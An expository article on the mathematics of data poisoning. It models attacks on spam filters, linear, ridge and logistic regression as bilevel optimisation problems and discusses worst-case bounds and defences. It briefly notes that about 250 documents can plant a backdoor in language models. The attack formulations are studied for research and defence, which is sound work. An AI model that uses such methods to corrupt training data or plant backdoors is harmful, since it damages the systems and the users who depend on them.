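# Mathematical models of data poisoning and their effect on supervised learning

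## The learning problem and what an attacker can change

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data so that the resulting model makes more mistakes, or particular mistakes that suit the attacker. It is one branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems under attack. In evasion, another branch, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and disguises its inputs. In its taxonomy of such attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was a program that generated signatures of computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Theorists have since studied how much damage a given amount of bad data can do to different learning methods, and whether there is a limit no attacker can exceed.

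Spam filters are a natural example because they train on mail that anyone can send. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, which scores a message by its words. The attacker sends messages full of words that are common in ordinary mail, and the recipient correctly marks them as spam. When the filter retrains on these messages, it learns to count the ordinary words as evidence of spam, and legitimate messages start to land in the spam folder. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of the attack. An attacker who has a sample of the victim's legitimate mail can copy its vocabulary, and an attacker without one can use a dictionary. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. Nelson and colleagues also built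 a focused attack that stopped the victim from receiving specific messages.

### Fitting a classifier

Supervised learning starts from examples that come with the right answer. Each is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, called features, and $y$ is the label. For a spam filter, the features might be the count of each word, and the label is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to any $x$. Most exact results on poisoning concern linear classifiers, which have a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$, together written $\theta$. A linear classifier computes the score $f_\theta(x) = w^\top x + b$ and uses its sign as the predicted label.

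The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. It is a straight line for two features and a flat surface (a hyperplane) for more than two. The weights determine its orientation and, together with the bias, its distance from the origin. An attacker who changes the fitted $\theta$ can therefore tilt the boundary, shift it, or do both.

Training picks $\theta$ by solving a minimisation problem on the training set $D$:

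$$\hat\theta(D)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(y\,f_\theta(x)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term is the average loss over the training set, or empirical risk, and the procedure takes its name, empirical risk minimisation, from it. The second term, with strength $\lambda \ge 0$, penalises large weights. The quantity $m = y\,f_\theta(x)$ is the margin. It is positive when the classifier gets the example right, and its size grows with the distance from the boundary. Three losses recur in the literature:

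- hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, which support vector machines (SVMs) use;
- logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which logistic regression uses;
- squared loss, $(1-m)^2$, which is ordinary least squares applied to labels of $\pm 1$.

What the user of the classifier cares about is the test error, the probability of a wrong label on a fresh clean example from the true distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{err}(\theta)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\operatorname{sign}(f_\theta(x))\neq y\big].$$

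The share of mistakes on a held-out test set estimates the error rate. Training minimises the convex losses above as surrogates for the error rate because a computer can minimise them efficiently, whereas finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general.

### Why surrogate loss and test error move differently

The error rate counts each mistake once, however bad it is. The surrogates charge by the margin:

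| Margin $m$ | Error | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 2.25 |
| −10 | 1 | 11 | 10.0 | 121 |

Squared loss even penalizes an example that lies far from the decision boundary on the correct side. Under all three losses, one badly misclassified example can outweigh many mild mistakes, which gives a poisoned point much of its influence.

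Consider a training set of 99 clean examples and one poisoned point, with hinge loss and no penalty term. Classifier A classifies every clean example correctly with a margin of at least 1 but gives the poisoned point a margin of −30, for a total loss of 31. Classifier B gives the poisoned point a margin of at least 1 but misclassifies ten clean examples, each with a margin of −0.5, for a total loss of 15. B has the lower loss, so training selects it over A, and the poisoned point raises the error rate on the clean data from zero to about 10%.

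An attacker would have much less influence over a learner who could minimise the number of mistakes directly. Suppose the best classifier for $n$ clean examples makes $E$ mistakes on them, and the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ points. That classifier makes at most $E+\varepsilon n$ mistakes on the enlarged set. The classifier the learner now picks makes no more than that in total, and so no more than that on the clean examples. The error rate on the clean training data therefore rises by at most $\varepsilon$. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, use the same threshold for test error, calling an attack effective when the increase exceeds the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$. An attack that far exceeds this threshold is usually exploiting the gap between the surrogate and the error rate.

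An attacker can also raise the loss without raising the error. If poisoning shrinks the margin of every clean example from 3 to 0.5, the average hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.5, but the predictions stay the same. A result about loss therefore does not necessarily hold for error, and papers differ in which of the two the attacker maximises.

### A game in three steps

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, set poisoning out as a game between an attacker and a learner, meaning whoever trains the model. Suya and colleagues use the same game:

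1. The learner collects the clean data $D_c$, which are $n$ independent samples from $p$.
2. The attacker chooses a set of poisoned points $D_p$, with $|D_p| \le \varepsilon n$ and every point inside a feasible set $\mathcal F$.
3. The learner trains on the union and ends up with $\hat\theta(D_c \cup D_p)$.

The attacker wants the final model to have a high test error, and the learner wants a low one. Because the attacker moves first but must anticipate the training in step 3, the attacker's task is an optimisation problem that contains the learner's own optimisation problem.

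Some versions of the game require exactly $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points and others allow fewer. The difference seldom matters. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the attacker does best by using all $\varepsilon n$ points.

More confusion comes from the denominator. Here $\varepsilon$ compares poisoned points with clean ones, while many papers, among them the survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, give the poisoned share of the whole training set. Writing that share as $\eta$,

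$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ and the poisoned share of the training set are almost equal when the budget is small, but the gap widens as the budget grows. A budget of $\varepsilon = 3\%$ gives a poisoned share of 2.9%, $\varepsilon = 30\%$ gives 23%, and $\varepsilon = 100\%$ gives 50%.

The number of poisoned samples may also be a better measure of an attack's size than the fraction $\varepsilon$. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and concludes that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their rate. If that number is fixed, $\varepsilon$ falls towards zero as the dataset grows. This finding concerns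 backdoors in language models and does not automatically apply to attacks that raise the overall error of a linear classifier, where most theorems use $\varepsilon$. Even if the fraction is what matters, poisoning a small fraction of a very large dataset can be cheap. The same survey puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, at roughly 60 dollars.

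### The feasible set

Without some limit on where poisoned points may lie, the game is often hopeless for the learner: as Steinhardt and colleagues note, even one unrestricted point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. The feasible set $\mathcal F$ supplies the limit. Part of it comes from the application. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1 after normalisation, and a word count is a whole number that cannot be negative. The rest comes from whatever filter the learner applies before training. Two filters that appear throughout the literature use the class centroids $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the average feature vectors of the two classes:

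$$\mathcal F_{\text{sphere}}=\{(x,y):\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2\le r_y\},\qquad
\mathcal F_{\text{slab}}=\{(x,y):|\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y\}.$$

The sphere filter discards points that are too far from their class centroid in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids, on the assumption that other directions matter less for telling the classes apart. The thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$ determine how much data the filters remove.

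In practice, a learner has to estimate the centroids from data that already contain the poison, so the attacker can shift the filter as well as the model. Steinhardt and colleagues studied both cases on images of handwritten ones and sevens with $\varepsilon = 30\%$. They computed an upper bound of 7% on the test error when the filter used the true centroids. Their attack raised the test error to 40% when the filter used centroids estimated from the poisoned data. A calculation that holds $\mathcal F$ fixed can therefore badly understate the danger to a learner who builds the filter from the training set.

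Membership of $\mathcal F$ also means only that a point would pass automatic rules. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, acknowledge that a human expert might still find such a point odd, but they study settings with too much data for anyone to inspect. On the Enron spam dataset, their attacks raised the test error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% with $\varepsilon = 3\%$, despite the filters.

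### What the attacker may change

The standard assumption is that the attacker adds points to the training data, and this is the most plausible assumption for systems that learn from the public. These systems constantly receive new product reviews, insurance claims or user feedback, which an attacker can submit, but the attacker would have to break into the database to change existing records. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same argument about data scraped from the internet.

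An attacker who can replace points is stronger than one who can only insert them, because each replacement also removes a clean example. The training set stays at $n$ examples, so replacing $k$ of them gives a poisoned share of $\eta = k/n$. Suya and colleagues warn that limits that allow for deletion and modification as well as insertion can be too pessimistic when the attacker can only insert. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) identifies deletion alone as a gap in the research, and observes that developers do something very similar, without malicious intent, when they remove harmful or unhelpful examples.

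In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes labels but not features. This suits an attacker who works as an annotator. Deliberate flips differ from random labelling mistakes because the attacker chooses which examples to mislabel.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the features too slightly for a person to notice, and the label remains correct. NIST defines the class more broadly, as any attack in which the attacker does not control the labels. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it. The 2008 spam attack also fits this definition, although its messages were entirely fabricated. Cinà and colleagues point out that clean-label attacks in the narrower sense assume control of almost the entire training set when they aim to degrade a neural network's overall performance, and they doubt that many real attackers have that control.

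### What the attacker wants

The usual goals differ mainly in which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. An indiscriminate attack aims to increase errors over the whole distribution $p$, which amounts to a denial of service. A targeted attack aims at one input or a few, such as a particular email that the attacker wants blocked. A subpopulation attack aims at every input of some kind, such as all messages from one employer. A backdoor attack aims at inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern that the attacker plants in the training data and later adds to any input that should fool the model. A backdoor attack therefore requires some control over inputs after deployment, which the other attacks do not.

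Attackers with narrower goals usually also need the model to behave normally elsewhere, which makes their attacks harder to notice. NIST observes that routine accuracy monitoring usually exposes an indiscriminate attack, while a targeted one may leave the overall test error almost unchanged. Normal behavior elsewhere matters even more when a company outsources training and checks the result on its own validation data, since a model with visibly poor accuracy would fail the check. Suya and colleagues concede that targeted and subpopulation attacks may be closer to what real attackers want, but they study indiscriminate attacks because these interfere with the basic statistical properties of learning. Much of the exact theory also focuses on indiscriminate attacks.

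### What the attacker knows

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lists four things an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features in use, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. Cinà and colleagues add the test inputs to this list. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, a black-box attacker has almost none, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between.

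Most mathematical analyses assume the white-box case, in which the attacker in step 2 of the game sees the clean data and knows exactly how the learner will train. Koh and colleagues also let the attacker see the test set. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early and influential paper from 2012, called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but kept it to allow a worst-case analysis. Steinhardt and colleagues add an argument from computer security that relying on secrecy is poor practice and that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details of a system. Full knowledge also simplifies the mathematics, because the attacker's problem becomes a fully specified maximisation, with no need to model beliefs about unseen data.

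Assuming a fully informed attacker makes some kinds of results less realistic than others. A proven upper bound on how much such an attacker can raise the error also holds for every less informed attacker with the same budget and feasible set, though it may be looser than a real learner needs. A successful white-box attack shows that damaging points exist, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider could find them. When a white-box attack fails, a better one may still succeed.

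Attackers with partial knowledge usually collect similar data, train a stand-in model, compute the poison against it and hope the poison also works on the real model. It often does, particularly when the two models are about equally complex, according to work reviewed in a survey by Cinà and colleagues. The survey also criticises several targeted attacks for being optimised and scored on the same test images, so their success rates may not hold if the lighting or camera angle changes. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) benchmarked published attacks under common conditions and found that reported success often depended on specific and sometimes unrealistic choices of network and training procedure. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) similarly criticises targeted attacks for assuming the attacker knows the exact target. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised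 Learning* (2026) still lists partial attacker knowledge as a topic for future work.

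## The attack as an optimisation problem inside another

Optimisation theorists call a problem that contains another one, as the attacker's does, bilevel. Let $L(D,\theta)$ be the total loss of model $\theta$ on dataset $D$, and let $\Omega(\theta)$ be the penalty on large weights. The general form is

$$\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F,\ |D_p|\le\varepsilon n} A(\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \big\{L(D_c,\theta)+L(D_p,\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)\big\}.$$

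The attacker controls the outer problem and the learner solves the inner one. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker's objective $A$ is usually $L(D_c,\hat\theta)$, the loss on the clean data. Attackers use the loss rather than the more natural error rate because the error rate changes only when an example crosses the decision boundary, so its gradient is usually zero.

Other attacks need only a different $A$:

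| Attack | Outer objective $A(\theta)$ |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | $L(D_c,\theta)$ |
| Targeted | $-\ell\big(y_{\text{adv}}\,f_\theta(x_t)\big)$, where $x_t$ is the target input and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants for it |
| Subpopulation | $L(G,\theta)$, where $G$ contains the clean examples of the chosen kind |

In a targeted attack, the attacker maximises a negative loss, which is the same as minimising the loss, so the attacker and the learner both minimise. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* therefore describes this as a min-min problem. An attacker who wants the model to behave normally on other inputs can subtract from $A$ a multiple of the loss on those inputs.

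The same structure covers attackers who modify existing data instead of adding more. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker shifts the responses of real training points by a limited total amount to raise a regression model's loss on an unmodified validation set. In *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022), the attacker adds faint noise to 9,000 of 45,000 images of handwritten digits. Both papers use poisoning mainly as a test case for general bilevel algorithms.

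### Why it is not a max-min problem

The attacker cares only about the clean data, while the learner also tries to fit the poisoned points and keep the weights small. If the attacker instead maximised exactly what the learner minimises, the game would be zero-sum and the problem would reduce to $\max_{D_p}\min_\theta$ of a single function.

A small example shows why this matters. A learner fits a line through the origin by least squares, with no penalty. The ten clean examples all have $x=1$ and response $y=1$, so the fitted slope is 1. The attacker can add one of two points:

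- The point $(0,-5)$ adds 25 to the learner's total loss, because every line through the origin predicts 0 there. The slope stays at 1 and the clean loss stays at zero.
- The point $(3,-1)$ pulls the slope down to 0.37. The total loss is only 8.4, but 4.0 of it falls on the clean examples.

An attacker who maximised the learner's total loss would pick the first point and do no damage at all.

Some work maximises the total loss over clean and poisoned points together, as *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) does in its attack on linear regression. The total loss is also useful for proving upper bounds. Because losses are never negative, the total is at least as large as the clean part, so its max-min value is an upper bound on the clean training loss. Steinhardt and colleagues use this version of the problem to derive their bounds.

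### Good attacks and worst attacks

For the convex losses used with linear models, the learner's problem has no false minima. The attacker's problem usually does have false maxima, because the fitted model depends on the poisoned features in a complicated way. In the example above, suppose the attacker must give the poisoned point the response $-1$ but may choose any $x$ between $-3$ and $3$. The fitted slope and the clean loss are then

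$$\hat\theta=\frac{10-x}{10+x^2},\qquad L(D_c,\hat\theta)=10\left(\frac{x(1+x)}{10+x^2}\right)^2 .$$

The clean loss is zero at $x=0$, where the point has no influence, and at $x=-1$, where it lies on the true line. Between them, the loss peaks at only 0.006. It rises to 1.0 at $x=-3$ and to 4.0 at $x=3$. An attacker who starts at $x=-2$ and keeps moving uphill stops at $x=-3$, where the loss is a quarter of its value at $x=3$.

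The point $x=-3$ is a local optimum because no small change improves on it, but the global optimum is $x=3$. Here the attacker could plot the curve to find it, but 50 poisoned points with 20 features each give a thousand variables, too many to search exhaustively. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

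A locally optimal attack gives a lower bound on the damage that poisoning can do. Proving that no attack does more requires an upper bound, which solvers get from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every real attack along with some impossible ones. The maximum of the relaxation therefore cannot be lower than the true maximum. Spatial branch-and-bound divides the ranges of the variables into pieces, solves a relaxation for each piece, and discards any piece whose upper bound is below the damage done by the best attack found so far. Optimisers call the highest upper bound among the remaining pieces the dual bound, and the damage done by the best attack the primal bound. The best attack is proven to be a worst case when the two bounds are equal.

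There is direct evidence that published attacks fall short of the worst case. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) compared a heuristic with bilevel attacks on linear classifiers and found that the heuristic did about as well, and sometimes better, with much less computation. A heuristic can beat a bilevel attack on the attacker's own objective only if the bilevel attack did not reach the global optimum.

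*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies a one-feature regression that databases use to predict where a record is stored. Adding poisoned points greedily, one at a time, does not always cause the largest possible loss in this setting, but the resulting loss is often close to a computed upper bound.

### Replacing the learner with an equation

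A strongly convex training objective curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimiser. If the objective is also smooth and the parameters are unconstrained, the minimiser is the only point where the gradient is zero. The attacker can therefore replace "$\hat\theta$ minimises the training objective" with an equation, the stationarity condition:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[L(D_c,\theta)+L(D_p,\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)\big]=0 .$$

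The result is an equivalent single-level problem in which the attacker chooses $D_p$ and $\theta$ together, subject to this equation. For learners with constraints or a hinge loss, the more general Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace the equation.

Having a single minimiser also means that the attacker need not guess which model the learner will pick. If several models fitted the data equally well, the attacker would have to make an assumption, which bilevel theory calls optimistic if the learner's pick suits the attacker and pessimistic if it does the opposite. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) points out that ridge regression, which is least squares with a quadratic penalty, needs no such assumption because its minimiser is unique.

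The rewritten problem is still hard because the poisoned features and the coefficients are both unknown and the stationarity condition multiplies them together. In ridge regression, the prediction for a poisoned point contains products of features and coefficients, and the condition multiplies that prediction by the features again, which gives polynomial equations with terms of degree three.

### Linear and ridge regression

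According to Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) was the first study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. It adapted gradient methods from attacks on classifiers, and its strongest attack produced a mean squared error (MSE) up to 6.83 times that of the baseline attack. In *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2021), Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues instead used the learner's optimality conditions to rewrite the attack as a single-level problem, which they gave to a commercial solver. They generated the poisoned points either all at once or in batches, partly because batches can help escape poor local optima found by the solver. On two realistic datasets, they report stronger attacks than a benchmark from the literature.

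Guedes-Ayala and colleagues extended this approach to categorical features, such as the neighbourhood of a house. A model usually represents a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so a poisoned point must have exactly one 1 in each row. Earlier attacks either left these entries alone or treated them as continuous numbers and rounded the result. Requiring whole numbers makes the problem mixed-integer, and it could be solved exactly only for toy cases with one poisoned point and at most two features of each type. With three poisoned points, the commercial solver Gurobi improved its solutions very slowly. On datasets of the usual benchmark size, it did not get beyond solving the first relaxation.

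They therefore used a heuristic instead, which optimises the numerical features locally, one batch at a time, while holding the other poisoned points fixed. For each point it then tries the categories with the largest coefficients and those with the smallest, and keeps whichever produces the larger error. On a house-price dataset with 300 training examples and all features included, this raised the training MSE 5% to 9% above that reached by the method of Şuvak and colleagues, for poisoned fractions between 4% and 20%. The increase on unseen data was 4% to 6%. With a weaker penalty ($\lambda=0.1$), the average increase on the training data grew from 22% at the smallest poisoned fraction to 36% at the largest.

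These gains also show how far the earlier attacks were from the worst case when an attacker can manipulate categories. An analyst who relied on the older method at $\lambda=0.1$ would have considerably underestimated the possible damage. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how close their own attacks are to the optimum.

### Logistic regression, step by step

Logistic regression has a less convenient stationarity condition, because it contains an S-shaped function instead of polynomials. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) rearranges the problem so that only one kind of difficult term remains. In this setting, the attacker adds $q$ points with labels fixed in advance and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1. The learner minimises the summed logistic loss plus $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$.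 The first feature of every example equals 1, so $\theta$ includes the bias.

For each example, let $t_i=-y_i\,\theta^\top x_i$, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The logistic loss is then $\phi(t_i)$, where $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^t)$ is the softplus function. Its derivative is the sigmoid $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Setting the gradient of the learner's objective to zero gives

$$2\lambda\theta=\sum_{i\in D_c}\sigma(t_i)\,y_i x_i+\sum_{k\in D_p}\sigma(t_k)\,y_k x_k .$$

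The coefficients are a weighted sum of the training examples. Each weight $\sigma(t_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so the examples it fits worst get the largest weights, but no weight can exceed 1.

**Removing the sigmoid.** The first step replaces each $\sigma(t_i)$ with a new variable $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. Some further condition must then force $\alpha_i$ to equal $\sigma(t_i)$, and the convex conjugate of the softplus function supplies it. The conjugate of $\phi$ is the largest value of $\alpha t-\phi(t)$ over all $t$, which works out as

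$$\phi^*(\alpha)=\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

By this definition, the gap $\phi(t)+\phi^*(\alpha)-\alpha t$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $\alpha=\sigma(t)$. At $t=0$, for example, $\alpha=0.5$ gives a gap of 0 and $\alpha=0.9$ gives 0.37. Multiplying the stationarity condition by $\theta$ shows that $\sum_i\alpha_i t_i=-2\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, so the gaps of all $N=n+q$ examples add up to

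$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\phi(t_i)+\phi^*(\alpha_i)\big]+2\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

The new problem replaces all the sigmoid equations with one convex inequality, which requires this sum to be at most zero. Since none of the gaps in the sum is negative, they must all be zero, so every $\alpha_i$ takes the correct value.

The same identity also repairs the attacker's objective. Maximising the clean loss means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general. Because the sum above equals zero at every valid solution, the clean loss also equals

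$$-\sum_{i\in D_c}\phi^*(\alpha_i)-\sum_{k\in D_p}\big[\phi(t_k)+\phi^*(\alpha_k)\big]-2\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 ,$$

which is concave and therefore has the right shape for maximisation.

**Changing variables.** The stationarity condition still multiplies $\alpha_k$ by the unknown features $x_k$. Defining $h_k=\alpha_k x_k$ makes the condition linear:

$$2\lambda\theta=\sum_{i\in D_c}\alpha_i y_i x_i+\sum_{k\in D_p}y_k h_k .$$

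The limits on the features become $0\le h_{k,j}\le\alpha_k$, and dividing $h_k$ by $\alpha_k$ recovers the poisoned point at the end.

**What remains.** The definition of $t_k$ for a poisoned point turns into

$$\alpha_k t_k=-y_k\,\theta^\top h_k .$$

Both sides of these equations contain products of two unknowns, called bilinear terms. Without the equations, the whole problem would be convex. A solver can bound each product with linear inequalities if both factors have known finite ranges, and the bounds tighten as it subdivides those ranges. The ranges follow from a limit on the coefficients. The all-zero model has a loss of $\log 2$ on every example, or $N\log 2$ in total. A model with very large coefficients would exceed that total through its penalty alone, so it cannot be the minimiser. Moreira Costa and colleagues prove that $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert_2<\sqrt{N\log 2/(2\lambda)}$ whatever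 points the attacker adds.

### Tests on eight datasets

Moreira Costa and colleagues first measured how much damage a local solver can do. They trained on 30% of each dataset with $\lambda=1$, split the poisoned points evenly between the two labels, and started the solver from five random positions. The table shows the average rise in test error over five random splits of the data. The last column comes from a separate search for the worst case on one split. It gives the gap between the best attack's loss and the dual bound, as a percentage of that loss.

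| Dataset | Rise in test error, $\varepsilon=5\%$ | Rise in test error, $\varepsilon=20\%$ | Remaining gap, $\varepsilon=5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 points | 9.9 points | 62.0% |
| Smarket (stock index) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 1.5 | 17.1 | 9.0% |
| College (type of university) | 14.4 | 18.5 | 23.1% |
| OJ (brand choice) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 19.9% |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 28.7 | 18.5% |
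| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.3% |
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 6.0% |

Suya and colleagues' threshold is a rise in error larger than $\varepsilon$. The attack passes it on College, Banknote and Spambase at $\varepsilon=5\%$, but only on Banknote and Spambase at $\varepsilon=20\%$. On Smarket, where the task is to predict whether the S&P 500 index will rise or fall, the clean model is already wrong 48.8% of the time, so it has very little predictive skill for the attack to degrade.

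On Spambase, the error barely changes between the smallest and largest budgets, but the clean training loss that the attacker maximises rises from about 908 to 998. The definitions of loss and error allow this difference, which arises because the additional poison makes the model more confidently wrong without changing many of its predictions. By the time the poisoned fraction reaches 10%, the model's predictions have almost no correlation with the true labels.

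Moreira Costa and colleagues do not claim to know why the attack does more damage on some datasets than on others. They sum the losses instead of averaging them, so the same $\lambda$ constrains a model less on a large dataset than on a small one. Spambase has roughly 20 times as many training examples as fgl, so comparing the two directly is unreliable.

Running the attack from all five starts took less than a second in total on average, except on Spambase, where it took 8 to 68 seconds. Proving that an attack is the worst possible was far harder. The team gave the open-source solver SCIP an hour for each of 128 runs, covering eight datasets, four budgets, two formulations and two sets of variable ranges, but no run certified a global optimum.

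The new formulation did narrow the uncertainty about the worst attack. On Biopsy with $\varepsilon=5\%$, the best attack found produced a clean loss of 45.6. A simple, solver-free formula caps the loss at 149.0. In an hour, the direct formulation could not improve on that cap, while the new formulation lowered it to 73.8. The worst attack's loss could therefore still be up to 62% higher than that of the best known attack, compared with 227% under the direct formulation. Over all the tests, the gap shrank by a median factor of 1.6 and by up to 4.35, with smaller improvements at larger budgets. These bounds are subject to the solvers' tolerances, and the new formulation slightly restricts the range of each $\alpha_i$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

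A small gap can also be uninformative. The simple formula's cap is close to $N\log 2$, the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half. On Smarket, the clean model's loss is already near that level, so an attack's loss cannot be far below the cap.

Even a tight bound on the loss may allow many errors. Each misclassified example adds at least $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the loss, so on Biopsy a loss of 73.8 allows up to 106 mistakes on about 205 clean training examples. The measured attack raised the test error by 1.4 percentage points. The true worst-case error rate could lie almost anywhere between these figures.

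The poisoned points are the main obstacle. Extra calculations considerably narrowed the ranges for the coefficients and the clean margins, but each poisoned point's $\alpha_k$ could still lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and the remaining bilinear terms depend on those variables.

### The smallest change that teaches a chosen model

Mei and Zhu turn the question around. Instead of asking how much damage a fixed budget can do, they start with a target model $\theta^*$ that the attacker wants the learner to end up with, and ask for the least conspicuous way to get there. If $X_0$ is the original table of features and $X$ the altered one, the attacker solves

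$$\min_{X}\ \tfrac12\lVert\hat\theta(X)-\theta^*\rVert_2^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert X-X_0\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the distance from the target. The second is the attacker's effort, measured as the sum of squared changes to the table, and $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between the two. The idea comes from machine teaching, where a teacher who knows how a student learns designs the best lesson. The attacker here edits existing records and may edit all of them.

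To solve the problem, Mei and Zhu also replace training with its optimality conditions, but they then follow the gradient. If the conditions are $g(\theta,D)=0$, the implicit function theorem shows how the fitted model responds to a change in the data:

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}=-\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial D}.$$

The attacker repeatedly makes a small change to the training data and retrains the model. In one experiment, the goal was to make a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word from every email would achieve this with an effort of 390, while the optimised attack needed 232. In another, the attacker made alcohol appear to be the only feature that predicts wine quality. The optimised attack on an SVM needed an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method.

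Whether these attacks are guaranteed to be the best possible depends on the learner. Mei and Zhu report a proof that their version of the SVM problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. They have no such guarantee for logistic regression, and Moreira Costa and colleagues observe that no one certified the attack on the spam filter as globally optimal.

For ordinary least squares, when the attacker changes only the responses, the optimal attack has an exact formula. The fitted coefficients are $\hat\theta=M(y_0+\delta)$, where $y_0$ holds the original responses, $\delta$ the changes and $M=(X_0^\top X_0)^{-1}X_0^\top$, so changing a response shifts the slope by a known multiple of that change. Mei and Zhu apply this to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The record has a downward slope of about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker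 wants to hide this sign of warming by changing the data as little as possible.

The optimal attack depends on how the attacker measures effort. Minimising the sum of squared changes alters nearly every year's value in proportion to the year's distance from 1950. By the formula, the largest changes are about 5 days, at the two ends of the record. Minimising the sum of absolute changes alters only the last year's value, by about 172 days. Both attacks produce a flat line, but the many small edits are harder to notice than the single large one, which anyone who plots the data would see as an outlier. Mei and Zhu suggest using such calculations for defence, by directing human reviewers to the records that an optimal attacker would be most likely to change.

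## How an injected point moves a fitted model

For least squares, an exact formula gives the effect of one injected point, and a single feature is enough to show how it works. Suppose ten clean examples have $x=1$ or $x=-1$, with $y=x$. A learner who fits a line through the origin with no penalty gets the slope

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{10}{10}=1,$$

and the sign of $\hat\theta x$ is the correct label for every example.

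An attacker who adds the point $(3,-3)$ subtracts 9 from the numerator and adds 9 to the denominator. The slope falls to $1/19$, or about 0.05. Every prediction is still correct, although the margins have almost vanished. If the attacker adds $(4,-4)$ instead, the slope becomes $-6/26$, or about $-0.23$, and every prediction is wrong.

Regression allows responses of $-3$ and $-4$, but a classifier's labels must be $\pm1$. With the label $-1$, the slope is $(10-x)/(10+x^2)$, which is negative only when $x$ exceeds 10. The attacker therefore needs a feature more than ten times as large as any in the clean data, and even a crude filter would catch that. The slope's lowest value is only about $-0.024$, at $x\approx20.5$, because a very shallow slope is enough to fit a label of $-1$ at such a distance. But the sign of the slope alone determines the predictions, so even this slope misclassifies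 every clean point.

### The exact update

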